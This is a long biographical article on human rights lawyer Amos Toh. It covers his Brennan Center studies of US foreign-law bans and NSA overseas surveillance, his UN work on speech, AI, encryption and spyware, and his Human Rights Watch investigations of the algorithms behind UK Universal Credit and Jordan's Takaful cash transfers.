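# Amos Toh: a career in human rights law, surveillance and artificial intelligence

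## Who is Amos Toh, and how did he come to work on surveillance?

Amos Toh is a lawyer and researcher who works on technology, state power and human rights. He is senior counsel and manager in the Liberty and National Security Program of the Brennan Center for Justice, a nonpartisan law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. The program works on surveillance, government secrecy and counterterrorism. Toh focuses on how the business of military AI is reshaping the conduct of war, according to his contributor page at Tech Policy Press.

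He had worked at the center once before, as Counsel and Katz Fellow from 2012 to 2015, on surveillance and on religious discrimination in counterterrorism. From 2015 to 2019 he advised David Kaye, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on that subject. He later became senior researcher on AI and human rights at Human Rights Watch. His investigations there focused on AI that degrades public services and exploits workers, according to the Brennan Center's *Amos Toh* page.

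### Training and first posts

According to the website of Kaye's UN team, Freedex's *Former UN Special Rapporteur*, Toh received a Bachelor of Laws from the National University of Singapore, where he ranked first in his class, and an LL.M., a master's degree in law, from New York University, both in 2012. NYU gave him the George Colin Award for distinction in its Traditional LL.M. program. An early contributor biography at HuffPost also lists the Wong Peng Koon Prize, for human rights research, and the Gary E. Moncrieffe Award, an annual prize for the top student of racism and the law.

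Before he turned to surveillance, Amos Toh worked on the design of constitutions in the Middle East after the Arab Spring. He was a research associate at NYU's Center for Constitutional Transitions and at the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance in Beirut. He then joined the Brennan Center as a legal fellow to examine how foreign and international law could advance civil rights reform in the United States, on issues including counterterrorism, mass incarceration and campaign finance.

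He has also been a non-governmental observer at the Guantanamo Bay pre-trial proceedings over the September 11 attacks, according to Just Security's *Amos Toh* page. The Pentagon office that runs those trials first invited such observers in 2003. According to its memo *New Non-Government Organization Observer Representatives Selection Policy* (Office of Military Commissions, 2013), it did so partly because of the groups' public reach and their experience in bringing human rights standards into criminal trials.

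### The campaign against foreign law

Toh's first long publication at the Brennan Center, *Foreign Law Bans* (2013), dealt with attempts to keep foreign law out of American courts. He wrote it with Matthew Duss and Faiza Patel, a director of the Liberty and National Security Program, and the Brennan Center published it that May with the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. They counted 32 states where lawmakers had introduced such bills. Oklahoma, Kansas, Louisiana, Tennessee and Arizona had enacted them, and South Dakota had passed a related ban on enforcing religious codes.

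The campaign began in Oklahoma. In November 2010, 70 percent of voters there approved a constitutional amendment that barred state courts from considering international law or Sharia, Islamic religious teaching and law. A federal judge blocked the amendment that same month. Its defenders could not name a case in which an Oklahoma court had applied Sharia, and the courts ultimately struck the amendment down as discrimination against Muslims.

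Campaigners then changed the wording. David Yerushalmi, an Arizona lawyer whom Patel and colleagues describe as the movement's leading figure, designed a model bill that referred only to foreign law, not Islam. He told *The New York Times* in 2011 that the new measures would appeal to a broader constituency. The model bill would void any ruling based even partly on a law or legal system that would not give the parties "the same fundamental liberties, rights, and privileges" as the federal and state constitutions.

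American judges apply foreign law quite often, usually because a contract calls for it or because a couple married or divorced abroad, and they refuse to apply it where it offends public policy. Some commentators thought the bills harmless because they seemed close to this practice. But the ordinary test is narrow, and a judge asks whether enforcing the particular rule or judgment in dispute would violate basic notions of justice. Polygamous marriages fail the test, as do judgments from corrupt proceedings. A foreign judgment reached without a jury passes if the proceedings were fundamentally fair, although the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in comparable American cases.

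The model bill shifted the test from the rule itself to the legal system it came from. Under that reading, a fair contract could be unenforceable because the country or religion whose law it used treats women unequally in other matters. The enacted versions varied considerably in how far they went.

| State | What the law requires of courts | Reach, as Patel and colleagues saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas, Oklahoma | Not to rely on foreign law unless the foreign system grants rights equivalent to the federal and state constitutions | Widest, because it covers mere reliance and puts whole systems on trial |
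| Arizona | Not to enforce foreign law that conflicts with federal or state law | Very wide, because a conflict with an ordinary statute is enough |
| Louisiana | Not to enforce foreign law that conflicts with constitutional rights | Wide, and the most common wording |
| Tennessee | To treat a violation of constitutional rights as a primary factor | Unclear, because judges keep some discretion |

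The best evidence for the feared reading came from Kansas. In *Soleimani v. Soleimani*, a state court considered a Muslim marriage contract that required the husband to pay his wife a lump sum on divorce. The judge refused to enforce it, chiefly because the evidence for the agreement was poor. But the judge also suggested that the new ban might void it as the product of a legal system "obnoxious to equal rights based on gender." The wife would have received more under the contract than she did under Kansas divorce law. Because the ban did not decide the case, *Soleimani* shows only that one judge found the broad reading plausible.

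Most of the other harms that Patel and colleagues described were predictions. Under traditional Jewish law only the husband can end a marriage, so some couples sign prenuptial agreements that make him pay a daily sum for as long as he refuses to divorce. A Kansas court might void such an agreement because the religious rule behind it is unequal, leaving the wife without protection against that rule. An American soldier who divorced in Japan by simple registration might be unable to remarry when he came home to Arizona.

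They also raised constitutional objections. A legislature that tells judges which sources they may consult intrudes on the judges' work. A Kansas court that refuses another state's judgment because foreign law figured in it may breach states' duty to honour one another's judgments. And a ban that upsets existing agreements may violate the Constitution's protection of contracts. All five states had exempted companies from their bans, which Patel and colleagues attributed to business lobbying.

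Andrew Harrod, who worked for a legal project of the Middle East Forum, attended the launch and wrote a rebuttal for the Forum, *The Center for American Progress' Willful Blindness*. An earlier Center for American Progress study had listed the Forum among the main sources of anti-Islam messages. Harrod drew on Stephen Gelé, a lawyer who had worked for the Louisiana ban. Gelé argued that most of the problem does not appear in published appeals, because trial judgments seldom circulate widely and an appeal in a divorce or custody case costs $10,000 to $50,000, so rulings that rest on Sharia may never become publicly known. Harrod added that the public-policy test often fails in practice because legislatures have rarely spelled out their policy on foreign law.

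The point about trial courts has some force. Patel and colleagues wrote that supporters of the bans had not cited "a single instance" of an American court relying on Sharia to resolve a dispute, but that is hard to reconcile with their own account of a New Jersey case. A trial judge there denied a restraining order to a woman who alleged that her husband had repeatedly raped her, partly because, in the judge's view, Sharia had no concept of sexual assault within marriage. She had to appeal to get the ruling reversed.

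Still, it was reversed under the ordinary rules. Matthew Franck of the conservative *National Review* went through the campaigners' 20 best cases and found seven in which a court had honoured any foreign law, not all of them involving Sharia. Nobody can count the unpublished rulings. Even if there are many, they would be a reason to enforce the public-policy test more closely, and it is hard to see how they would justify passing judgment on whole legal systems.

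Alabama's voters approved another ban in November 2014, making theirs the ninth state to restrict foreign law in this way, according to Just Security's *The Hidden Costs of Alabama's Anti-Foreign Law Measure*. The ban's main clause sounds modest, but its definition of "foreign law" includes any legal "system" used outside the United States, so the same problem as in Kansas could arise in Alabama.

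### Spying abroad under Executive Order 12333

Toh's other subject at the center was surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked a large archive of its documents. The debate in the United States was mostly about domestic surveillance, especially the NSA's store of Americans' telephone records, which Congress restricted in 2015. Toh, Patel and Elizabeth Goitein, the program's other co-director, studied the NSA's much larger overseas operations.

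*Overseas Surveillance in an Interconnected World* (Toh, Patel and Goitein, 2016) draws on leaked and declassified documents and the few rules the government had published. It came out in March 2016, after Toh had joined the UN team, and its author note includes a disclaimer that the study does not purport to represent the Special Rapporteur's views.

The NSA conducts most of its surveillance abroad under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. The order allows intelligence agencies to collect, keep and share "foreign intelligence", which it defines to include information about the capabilities, intentions and activities of foreign powers, organisations or persons. Since "persons" means any foreigner, an email from a Londoner to a cousin in Ohio can qualify. For information about Americans, each agency must follow procedures that the Attorney General has approved. More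 than three decades later, four agencies, including the Treasury and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), had still not finished writing theirs. Jaycox (2021) quotes a government handbook that calls the order's implementation a "maze."

Since 2008, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has required the government to get an order from a special court before it intentionally targets an American overseas. The requirement does not apply to a programme that records everybody, because such a programme does not target anyone in particular.

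Under a programme codenamed MYSTIC, the NSA gathered the numbers, dates, times and destinations of every mobile phone call to, from and within the Bahamas, Mexico, Kenya, the Philippines and Afghanistan. In the Bahamas and Afghanistan, a system called SOMALGET also recorded the calls themselves and kept the audio for 30 days. To illustrate the consequences, Toh and colleagues invented a tourist, Mary from Milwaukee. While Mary is on holiday in the Bahamas, her daughter rings to say that she has broken up with her boyfriend, and the next day Mary's bank calls about foreign charges on her card. The NSA now has a record of both calls and can listen to them for a month, although nobody suspects Mary, her daughter or the bank of anything.

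Americans who stay at home are exposed as well. POGO's *Executive Order 12333* explains that when the Reagan order was new, spying abroad focused on specific targets and was unlikely to catch many Americans. Today cloud companies keep customers' data in centres from Ireland to Singapore and Chile, with backup copies in several places, so an email between two people in Milwaukee may sit on a foreign server. Websites also load advertisements and videos from other companies' servers, and Toh and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.7 percent of visits to popular sites have some foreign component. The number of Americans in NSA databases is unknown, though a former State Department official put it at "millions, or hundreds of millions".

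Much of the study is about what "collected" means, because the privacy rules apply only once the NSA has collected something. Suppose Mary sends an encrypted email to Sam in Sudan and the NSA copies it from an undersea cable. In ordinary English, the NSA has collected the email. Under the Defense Department's procedures, the email is collected only when someone makes it intelligible, here by breaking the encryption. Under the NSA's own procedures, it is collected even later, when an analyst searches for Sam's address and selects the message. On that reading, the NSA could store raw, unselected data without limit. Toh and colleagues inferred this from the text of the rules, since the government had not explained how it applied them.

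"Targeted" surveillance was also broader than the term suggests. A directive that President Obama issued in 2014 limited the use of data gathered in "bulk" to six purposes, such as countering terrorism and espionage. But data counted as bulk only if the NSA gathered and stored it without search terms. If the agency copied an entire stream, held it temporarily and ran search terms over it to decide what to keep, the operation counted as targeted. A search term could be a subject as well as a person or phone number, so emails between two friends arguing about a war in the news could match. Possible subjects included "Yemen" and "nuclear proliferation", and NSA training slides also gave oil sales and economics as examples.

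MUSCULAR, a joint operation between the NSA and Britain's signals intelligence agency, would have met this definition. The two agencies tapped cables inside Yahoo's and Google's networks and filtered the data passing through them. In 30 days around the start of 2013, the NSA selected more than 180 million new records and sent them to its headquarters.

The government answered that analysts do not choose for themselves what to listen to. Search terms must serve intelligence priorities that several agencies set through a formal process, and two people must approve each term. Toh and colleagues replied that the priorities were broad, since their public summary named whole countries, and that internal approval is a poor substitute for a legal limit.

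They made a similar complaint about oversight. No court reviews operations that rest on the order alone. People rarely learn that the NSA has their messages, so they cannot easily show that they have standing to sue. In 2016 there was no case law on whether the programmes were constitutional. Congress saw less of the programmes than of surveillance under FISA. EPIC's *Executive Order 12333* quotes Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, acknowledging in August 2013 that the committee did not get the same number of official reports on them. The agencies' own watchdogs reviewed the programmes, but mostly in secret.

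Toh and colleagues asked the government to publish its rules, its legal interpretations and statistics on Americans' data. They did not propose abolishing the order or requiring a traditional warrant for every foreign target, and they closed with 16 questions they could not answer from the public record. This caution suited the evidence, much of which consisted of leaked fragments.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier shared the findings in Schneier on Security's *Brennan Center Report on NSA Overseas Spying and Executive Order 12333*. Marcy Wheeler, a journalist who covers surveillance closely, welcomed the attention to the order in emptywheel's *The Blind Spots Brennan Center's EO 12333 Report* (2016), but thought the study had missed some of the biggest dangers to Americans.

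Wheeler's most damaging point concerned the Special Procedures for Communications Metadata Analysis (SPCMA), a set of rules from 2007. These let the NSA analyse metadata it had gathered overseas about Americans' communications, such as who contacted whom and when. The rules declared that such analysis was not "interception" or "selection", the kind of word game that Toh and colleagues had criticised elsewhere. By 2011, Wheeler wrote, the agency was using SPCMA to replace part of its domestic phone and internet dragnet, with looser limits on purpose and sharing. Mary from Milwaukee was hypothetical, but SPCMA was a documented programme whose stated purpose included analysing Americans' data. Wheeler argued that a politician who could cite it would be much harder to dismiss as speculative. The omission of SPCMA is difficult to defend, and Patel did not reply when Wheeler asked about it.

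Wheeler also faulted the focus on the NSA. The DEA and the FBI can build criminal cases against Americans, which the NSA cannot, and she believed that they followed the rules less strictly. Toh and colleagues had partly addressed this by describing reports that the DEA used NSA intelligence to open investigations and then disguised where the tip had come from. Wheeler's broader charge was that they had studied law apart from technology and bureaucracy. For example, they called XKEYSCORE, the NSA's main search tool, a database, when it is a system of linked machines around the world that exploits the way internet traffic flows. Her charge seems fair for the history and the engineering, but less so for cloud storage and web traffic, which they explained briefly.

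Executive Order 12333 is still in force. President George W. Bush made the last major revision in 2008, over objections from the American Civil Liberties Union that it weakened protections against domestic spying, as Aftergood reported in *A New Executive Order on Intelligence Activities* (2008). Later in 2016, after Toh and colleagues wrote, the Defense Department replaced its 1982 procedures under the order. In 2022, President Biden issued a separate order with new safeguards for signals intelligence.

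Executive Order 12333 has no expiry date, so lawmakers get no regular chance to bargain over it. By contrast, Section 702 of FISA, which allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies, needs periodic renewal by Congress. In June 2026 Congress refused to renew it amid a dispute over privacy, DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday*.

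The Steady State's *Executive Order 12333*, written after September 2025, treats the order as a safeguard against a president who wants to turn foreign intelligence agencies on domestic opponents. That is compatible with what Toh and colleagues found, since an order can restrain spying at home and still permit a great deal of it abroad. Patel (2026) returns to the subject in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, arguing that the use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, erodes the rules meant to protect Americans' civil liberties from foreign intelligence surveillance.

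## What did he do for the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression?

Toh was legal adviser to David Kaye, who was Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression from August 2014 to July 2020, according to Freedex. Kaye was also a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, where he directed the International Justice Clinic. As his legal adviser, Toh coordinated research by the clinic's students. A Special Rapporteur is unpaid and can criticise but cannot compel anyone to act. The rapporteur collects evidence from governments, companies and campaigners, visits countries, writes to governments about particular laws or cases, and reports to the Human Rights Council and the UN General Assembly.

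Kaye signed the reports, so it is impossible to tell which arguments came from Toh, but the footnotes give a rough idea of his share. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2016), which mapped how technology companies affect free expression, Kaye thanked Toh and the students for their assistance. In another *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2017), on companies that provide internet access, he thanked Toh, by then also a Ford Foundation Fellow at Irvine, for "expert research and analysis". Toh coordinated and edited the annex to that report, *Supplementary Materials Accompanying Annual Report A/HRC/35/22* (UN Human Rights Council, 2017). Kaye gave him the fullest credit in a report on AI, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Kaye, 2018), writing that Toh and Carly Nyst, co-author of a study of state-sponsored trolling, had contributed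 "essential research and drafting".

### The test for restricting speech

Kaye based his legal analysis on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the states that have joined it. Under Article 19, the right to hold an opinion is absolute. Governments may limit the right to express an opinion, or to seek and receive information, only under the conditions in Article 19(3).

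The restriction must be set out in a law that is public and precise enough to tell people what it forbids and to prevent officials from deciding as they please. It must serve an aim that the treaty lists: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. It must also be necessary, which means more than useful or reasonable. The government has to prove a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

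In 2017 Kaye applied these conditions to internet shutdowns. The campaign group Access Now had counted 15 of them in 2015 and 56 in 2016. Chad cut off the internet and social media several times in 2016 without a meaningful explanation, and Kaye presumed that it had acted unlawfully. Authorities in India, Algeria, Ethiopia and Iraq allegedly ordered shutdowns during school or university exams. Kaye pointed out that a working network can help the police, as it did during the 2011 disturbances in London, when the authorities used social media to identify perpetrators and spread accurate information. A shutdown also cuts everybody off from emergency services, banking and health information. He concluded that shutdowns "invariably" fail the necessity condition. His few examples don't prove that claim, but under the test the burden of proof lies with the government.

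The same steps apply to an AI content filter. Suppose a government orders social media companies to run a filter that deletes "extremist" posts. If the law does not define extremism, the order fails at once, since neither users nor engineers can know what it covers. If the law limits the term to incitement to violence, the order has a legitimate aim, which is to protect public order. Necessity is harder to show, because the filter may delete a journalist's report on an attack along with the attackers' propaganda. If human reviewers could check the flagged posts and remove only the propaganda, the government has not chosen the least intrusive measure.

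### Can human rights law apply to companies?

Different standards apply if a company installs the same filter by choice. Kaye acknowledged in 2016 that human rights law does not generally govern private business directly, so he turned to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these, a company should publicly commit to respecting human rights and investigate how its products and decisions might harm people, a process known as due diligence. It should prevent or reduce the harm, tell the public how it is doing so, and provide a remedy when it has contributed to abuse. These responsibilities apply wherever the company operates, even if the local government neglects its own.

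The main objection is that the principles are expectations, so a company that ignores them breaks no treaty. Its profits may even depend on ignoring them. The Article 19(3) test is also hard to apply to companies, because terms of service are not legislation and few people would want Facebook to decide what national security requires.

Similar doubts came up at a November 2018 workshop on online hate speech in Berlin, which Kaye co-organised with support from the German development ministry (Freedex, *Berlin workshop on social media, hate speech and local engagement*, 2019). Toh and two students compiled the *Summary of Multi-Stakeholder Workshop on Hate Speech* (Anderson and Hughes, 2019). Participants discussed NetzDG, a German law meant to make social media companies police illegal hate speech more effectively. Many thought its reference to "obviously illegal content" was so vague that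 companies would delete lawful posts, and they objected to giving private firms the final say over what is legal. A few answered that the law only made companies comply with rules that already bound individuals. The government had not yet fined anyone under it.

Myanmar was an example of the opposite failure. By 2018 about 20 million of its 53 million people used Facebook, and for many of them it was the whole internet. Soldiers and civilians used it to incite violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, more than 700,000 of whom fled the country. Facebook had relied mostly on outside groups to report hate speech, and its software could not process Burmese characters. By the time of the workshop it had hired 100 reviewers who could read Burmese, but they worked from another country, and some participants feared that the reviewers were biased against the Rohingya. The workshop recommended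 that platforms assess the human rights risks in the countries where they operate or hope to, and then consult local groups regularly.

Kaye answered the objection largely on practical grounds, arguing in *Report on Content Regulation* (Kaye, 2018) that human rights law gives companies the tools to counter authoritarian demands. The UN Human Rights Council's copy of that report thanks Toh as legal adviser. Some in Berlin added that rules written in Silicon Valley reflect Western values and invite a backlash, while international standards carry more legitimacy. Just Security's *Freedom of Expression and the Digital Access Industry* makes the related argument that companies have the economic weight to push back against governments and can spot risks before they materialise.

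This partly answers the objection. It explains why a platform under pressure from a censor might want to cite international law, but it gives a company much less reason to follow that law when doing so would drive away customers.

### The report on artificial intelligence

The 2018 report on AI is mostly about the systems that decide what people see online. In it, Kaye called artificial general intelligence, a computer system that equals or surpasses human intelligence in many fields, "still-distant". By late 2026, however, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

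Kaye thought AI's automation, data analysis and adaptability deserved scrutiny. Automation removes people from part of a decision. This can reduce bias, since a border system that flags travellers by criminal history or visa status depends less on an officer's impression of their ethnicity or religion. But those records may be biased too, and officials who trust the system may not check. In analysing data, AI can find correlations that aren't causal and can identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Because machine-learning systems adapt, they can reach conclusions their designers did not foresee, which makes it harder to prevent harm or hold anyone responsible for it.

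He then looked at how companies used these systems. Search engines and social media feeds rank content by predicting what will interest each user. This helps people find things, but it can bury independent work that attracts few clicks and promote inflammatory posts that attract many. Users rarely know how the ranking works.

Companies use AI in content moderation to find banned material. Instagram's DeepText filter treated the word "Mexican" as a slur because its data associated the word with "illegal". Kaye argued that companies lose little by removing too much, so such errors are likely to persist and to fall hardest on vulnerable groups. He also wrote that algorithms could not evaluate cultural context or detect irony. Language models have since become much better at both, but a better filter can still remove posts without users knowing why.

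His third concern was advertising. Companies collect personal data to predict what each person will respond to, and advertisers use the predictions to target consumers and voters individually. Some job and housing advertisers had used targeting to exclude older workers, women or ethnic minorities.

AI puts several rights at risk besides free expression. It threatens privacy because it can infer a person's sexual orientation, health or politics from data given for another purpose, which makes consent nearly meaningless. Facial recognition raised a problem of discrimination because it made errors up to 20 percent of the time for women and people with darker skin. AI also weakens the right to a remedy, because people often do not know that an algorithm made a decision about them, and another algorithm may handle their complaint.

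The most difficult legal question was whether a dominant search engine could interfere with the right to hold an opinion by ranking results in a way that users take for objective. The UN Human Rights Committee had found that coercive offers of better treatment can interfere with this right. Kaye left the question about search engines open and asked for more research. His caution was sensible because the right is absolute, so if a search ranking did count as interference, no law or public aim could justify it.

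Kaye wanted governments to consult the public and assess the effects on human rights before buying or using an AI system, and to let independent experts audit it regularly afterwards. He also wanted them to stop a few companies from monopolising AI. He was wary of a single comprehensive law, which might be too strict or too lax for a changing field, and leaned towards rules for particular sectors and better use of data protection law. Toh later returned to AI regulation at Human Rights Watch.

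Kaye believed companies should tell people when AI selects or removes content, and publish how often users challenge removals and win. He wanted people rather than machines to review complaints. He also asked companies to base their ethics codes on human rights law, since he suspected that enthusiasm for ethics was often a way to resist regulation. Freedex (2018) wrote in a summary that ethics frameworks "are not enough".

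The proposals on audits were the most concrete. Companies feared that audits would expose their trade secrets, but Kaye noted that they could give their algorithms to a third party in confidence. Makers of gambling machines in Australia and New Zealand already had to submit their algorithms to regulators. He also recommended that companies make all AI code fully auditable. This is hard to reconcile with his own observation that even an expert may not be able to follow a system's logic. Much of a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from data, so reading the code may reveal little. His other proposal, to keep checking the results for discrimination, looks more useful.

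### Encryption, official secrets and spyware

In July 2018 Toh announced a research paper on encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. The paper, the UN Human Rights Council's *Encryption and Anonymity follow-up report* (2018), does not name him. It updated a 2015 study by Kaye and found that states had increased their efforts to weaken encryption. Some wanted companies to build "backdoors", deliberate weaknesses through which the police could read protected messages. Kaye argued that backdoors endanger every user because criminals can find them too, and that governments had not shown they met the necessity condition, since there were many other ways to investigate.

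After a 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to disable the security features on a suspect's iPhone. The FBI dropped the request when an outside party helped it get into the phone. Kaye wanted an independent court to approve each use of such hacking. He also asked companies to give users the strongest privacy settings by default. WhatsApp had encrypted all messages from sender to recipient since 2016, while Facebook Messenger and Telegram users had to turn on that protection themselves.

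Toh also publicised the mandate's opposition to an Australian bill on espionage and foreign interference. In February 2018 Kaye and the rapporteurs on counter-terrorism and human rights defenders asked Australia's parliament to reconsider it. They warned that several offences would expose journalists, activists and academics to prosecution merely for receiving government information (UN Special Rapporteurs, 2018). According to CIVICUS Monitor, the maximum sentence was 20 years, and the government argued that it needed the bill to counter influence from states such as China and Russia.

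The rapporteurs did not dispute that espionage was a legitimate concern. They wanted a defence for disclosures in the public interest, a narrower definition of national security and safe channels for whistleblowers, as Toh explained in Freedex's *UN Human Rights Experts urge Australian Parliament to Reconsider Draconian Espionage Bill* (2018). Parliament passed the bill anyway. Amnesty International Australia complained in *Passing of draconian laws throws Australian rights and freedoms under the bus* that charities could now commit a crime by telling the UN about human rights violations. The offences were under official review in 2025, when the Australian Human Rights Commission submitted *Review of Australia's espionage, foreign interference, sabotage and theft of trade secrets* (2025).

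Toh's last major project for Kaye was about companies that sell spyware to governments. He posted the request for evidence, Freedex's *Call for Submissions* (2018), that December. Kaye thanked him and four others from the clinic in the resulting report, the UN Human Rights Council's *Surveillance and human rights* (2019).

One of its main examples was Pegasus, an NSO Group program that can break into a phone and monitor its owner remotely. In Mexico, journalists, politicians and UN investigators received messages with links that would install it. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found Pegasus being used against people in 45 countries. Kaye acknowledged that some companies might sincerely intend their products for lawful investigations, but nobody could check, because almost all public knowledge of the industry came from journalists and independent researchers. For the same reason,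 his evidence could show serious abuse but not what proportion of spyware use was abusive.

The Guiding Principles were not enough here. NSO said it had a business ethics committee and would investigate misuse, but did not make clear whether "misuse" included human rights violations. Another seller, Hacking Team, said it checked customers for evidence of abuses, but did not explain what it did with the findings. Kaye concluded that this self-regulation lacked substance. Export controls were little better, because the main international agreement on them was non-binding and dealt with security threats rather than human rights.

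He therefore called for an immediate moratorium on the global sale and transfer of private surveillance tools until governments had put strict safeguards in place. When he presented the report, he extended the call to the use of these tools, according to Freedex's *UN expert calls for immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use* (2019). The shift from companies to states made sense because a spyware firm whose customers want to watch their critics has little reason to turn them away, and only governments can forbid the sale. The Council was still dealing with the problem in June 2026, when another rapporteur, Gina Romero, presented a report on how digital surveillance deters people from protesting and organising, as Ghosh (2026) describes in *On the State's Radar*.

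## What did he investigate at Human Rights Watch?

Toh led work on how AI and similar technologies affect poverty and inequality at Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates human rights abuses. He also coordinated its positions on AI governance, according to his staff biography. He was writing for the organisation by November 2019, according to its list of his articles, and his last article there is dated 7 February 2024. His author page described him as a former employee by late July 2024, so he probably left in the first half of that year, before he returned to national security work.

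Toh's two long investigations examined welfare systems in the United Kingdom and Jordan. The British system followed fixed rules and showed no sign of machine learning, and outsiders could not tell whether the Jordanian one used AI. Toh argued that any algorithm can threaten people's rights if a government misuses it.

### Universal Credit

Toh researched and wrote *Automated Hardship*, a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit that came out in September 2020. Universal Credit is a monthly British benefit for people of working age who are unemployed or on low pay. The government began to introduce it in 2013 to replace six older benefits. The report draws on 35 interviews from March to July 2020, 14 of them with claimants and the rest mainly with benefits advisers, charities and food bank volunteers. Twelve of the claimants lived in North East England and two in London.

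The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calculates each award by computer. It starts with the most a household could receive, given its rent, children and other needs, and deducts 63 pence for every pound of earnings. Parents and people whose health limits their work may keep part of their pay, the "work allowance", before this deduction applies. The computer gets earnings figures from the tax authority, to which employers report every wage payment.

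The trouble came from the dates. Each claimant has a fixed one-month "assessment period", which starts on the day of the month when they first claimed. The computer added up all the pay that arrived in that period. It had the amount and date of each payment but not the weeks of work the payment covered.

Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter, earned £472 a month, which her employer paid on the last working day. Her assessment period began on the last day of the month. 31 March 2018 was a Saturday and the day before was Good Friday, so her wages arrived on Thursday 29 March, two days before her next assessment period began. They therefore fell in the same period as her February wages. The table shows the effect, using the maximum award of about £950 and the work allowance of £192 given in the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors*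 (2020).

| Assessment period in 2018 | Wages counted | Wages above the allowance | Deduction (63%) | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 27 February | £472 | £280 | £176 | £774 |
| 28 February to 30 March | £944 | £752 | £474 | £476 |
| 31 March to 29 April | £0 | £0 | £0 | £950 |

Johnson's job and pay had not changed. But the DWP pays each award about a week after the period ends, so in April she would have had her March wages and £476, or £948 in all, instead of the usual £1,246. The larger award in May would not have made up the difference, because the two months brought her £1,426 in benefit, and two ordinary months would have brought £1,548. She lost about £121 because she had no wages in the third period to set the allowance against. This happened four times in 2018, for a total of £484, which is close to her own estimate of about £500 a year.

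Toh found the same pattern in the case of "Janet R.", a single mother in London. Her first payment, in March 2020, was £388, more than £1,000 short of what she needed for rent, bills and her two children. A helpline agent told her the amount was correct and offered her food bank vouchers. Her next two payments were £2,020 and £1,406.

Johnson and three other single mothers had already taken the government to court. The High Court ruled in their favour in January 2019, holding that the DWP had misread its own regulations. On 22 June 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the regulations did require the DWP to count pay when it arrived, but it still ruled for the mothers because it was irrational not to make an exception for people in their position. Irrationality is very hard to prove in English law, since the court must find that no reasonable minister would have made the same choice.

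The government accepted that the results were arbitrary but argued that a system for millions of people needs simple rules that a computer can apply. Officials said that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting a single case by hand would take an hour and a half. Lady Justice Rose answered that weekends and bank holidays are predictable years ahead, so a program could spot two similar payments and move one of them. She also pointed out that the flaw discouraged work. One of the mothers had given up her plan to become an occupational therapist because the health service pays its staff on the last working day of the month. According to Leigh Day, Johnson's law firm, the judges accepted that the problem might affect up to 85,000 claimants.

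When he published his findings three months later, Toh said that the government had put "a flawed algorithm in charge" of people's rent and food money (Human Rights Watch (2020)). In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, the legal scholar Jed Meers also traced the problem to the design of the computer system. In light of the appeal ruling, this explanation is only half right, because the computer did what the regulations required. The fault lay with the ministers who wrote the regulations and refused to change them.

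The investigation's main contribution was its evidence on people whom the ruling did not help. A survey by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, found that over 40 percent of claimants were paid weekly, fortnightly or every four weeks. A worker paid weekly receives five wages in one assessment period about four times a year. "John S.", a garden centre worker in Newcastle who was paid every four weeks, said that Universal Credit had left him £2,500 in debt. "Mary G." claimed just before receiving her final wages from a job she had lost, and would have received about £100 more if she had waited a week (Human Rights Watch).

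Toh also criticised the five-week wait for a first payment and the requirement to manage claims online. "George S." could not read or write, and the DWP cut his benefit three times because he had not recorded his job search on a computer. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common these problems were, but the court evidence and the DWP's documents confirm how the earnings calculation worked.

Toh recommended that the DWP assess earnings weekly or fortnightly, or average them over several months. He also wanted it to offer grants instead of loans during the five-week wait, and to let more people apply by telephone, in person or on paper. The DWP answered neither his letter nor his freedom of information request before publication. It publicly credited automation with getting it through the first months of the pandemic, when 3.4 million people applied. Toh replied that the department had also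 moved 10,000 staff onto claims and set up a service to telephone applicants.

In November 2020 the government fixed the narrow problem of two monthly wages falling into one period by letting the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) move one of them to another. Revenuebenefits notes that this applies only to monthly pay, and the DWP's 2024 guidance to Parliament still ruled out averaging. Workers on four-weekly pay also lost an important case. In July 2020 the High Court found for a mother whose benefit the DWP had capped because she was paid every four weeks, although she worked enough hours to escape the cap. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in October 2021, as Hall explains in *UC*.

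### Cash transfers in Jordan

Toh's second investigation examined who gets any money at all from Takaful ("solidarity"), a cash transfer programme that Jordan launched in 2019 with loans from the World Bank. The programme was meant to soften the effect of economic reforms that had raised taxes and electricity prices. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), which Toh wrote with research help from colleagues, is based on 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, at least 36 of them with people who had applied to Takaful. The researchers also analysed 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups.

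Takaful uses algorithmic poverty targeting, in which a formula ranks households by estimated need. Many poor people work informally and have no payslips, so officials estimate their income from things they can observe, such as housing, cars and schooling. Economists call this a proxy means test.

Jordan's National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, selects households in two stages. It first checks that the head of the household is a Jordanian citizen who does not work for the state or the army, and that the household is below the official poverty line. Most of the data comes from a registry that draws on 37 government agencies. The formula then combines 57 weighted indicators into an estimate of the household's income and wealth. If the family has declared a higher income than the estimate, the fund uses the declared figure. The fund enrols the poorest household first and works up the ranking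 until the places run out. Families receive 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month.

The fund would not publish the full list of indicators or their weights, saying they were for internal use and changed constantly. It did explain some indicators to Toh, and several of these can easily make a poor family look better off than it is.

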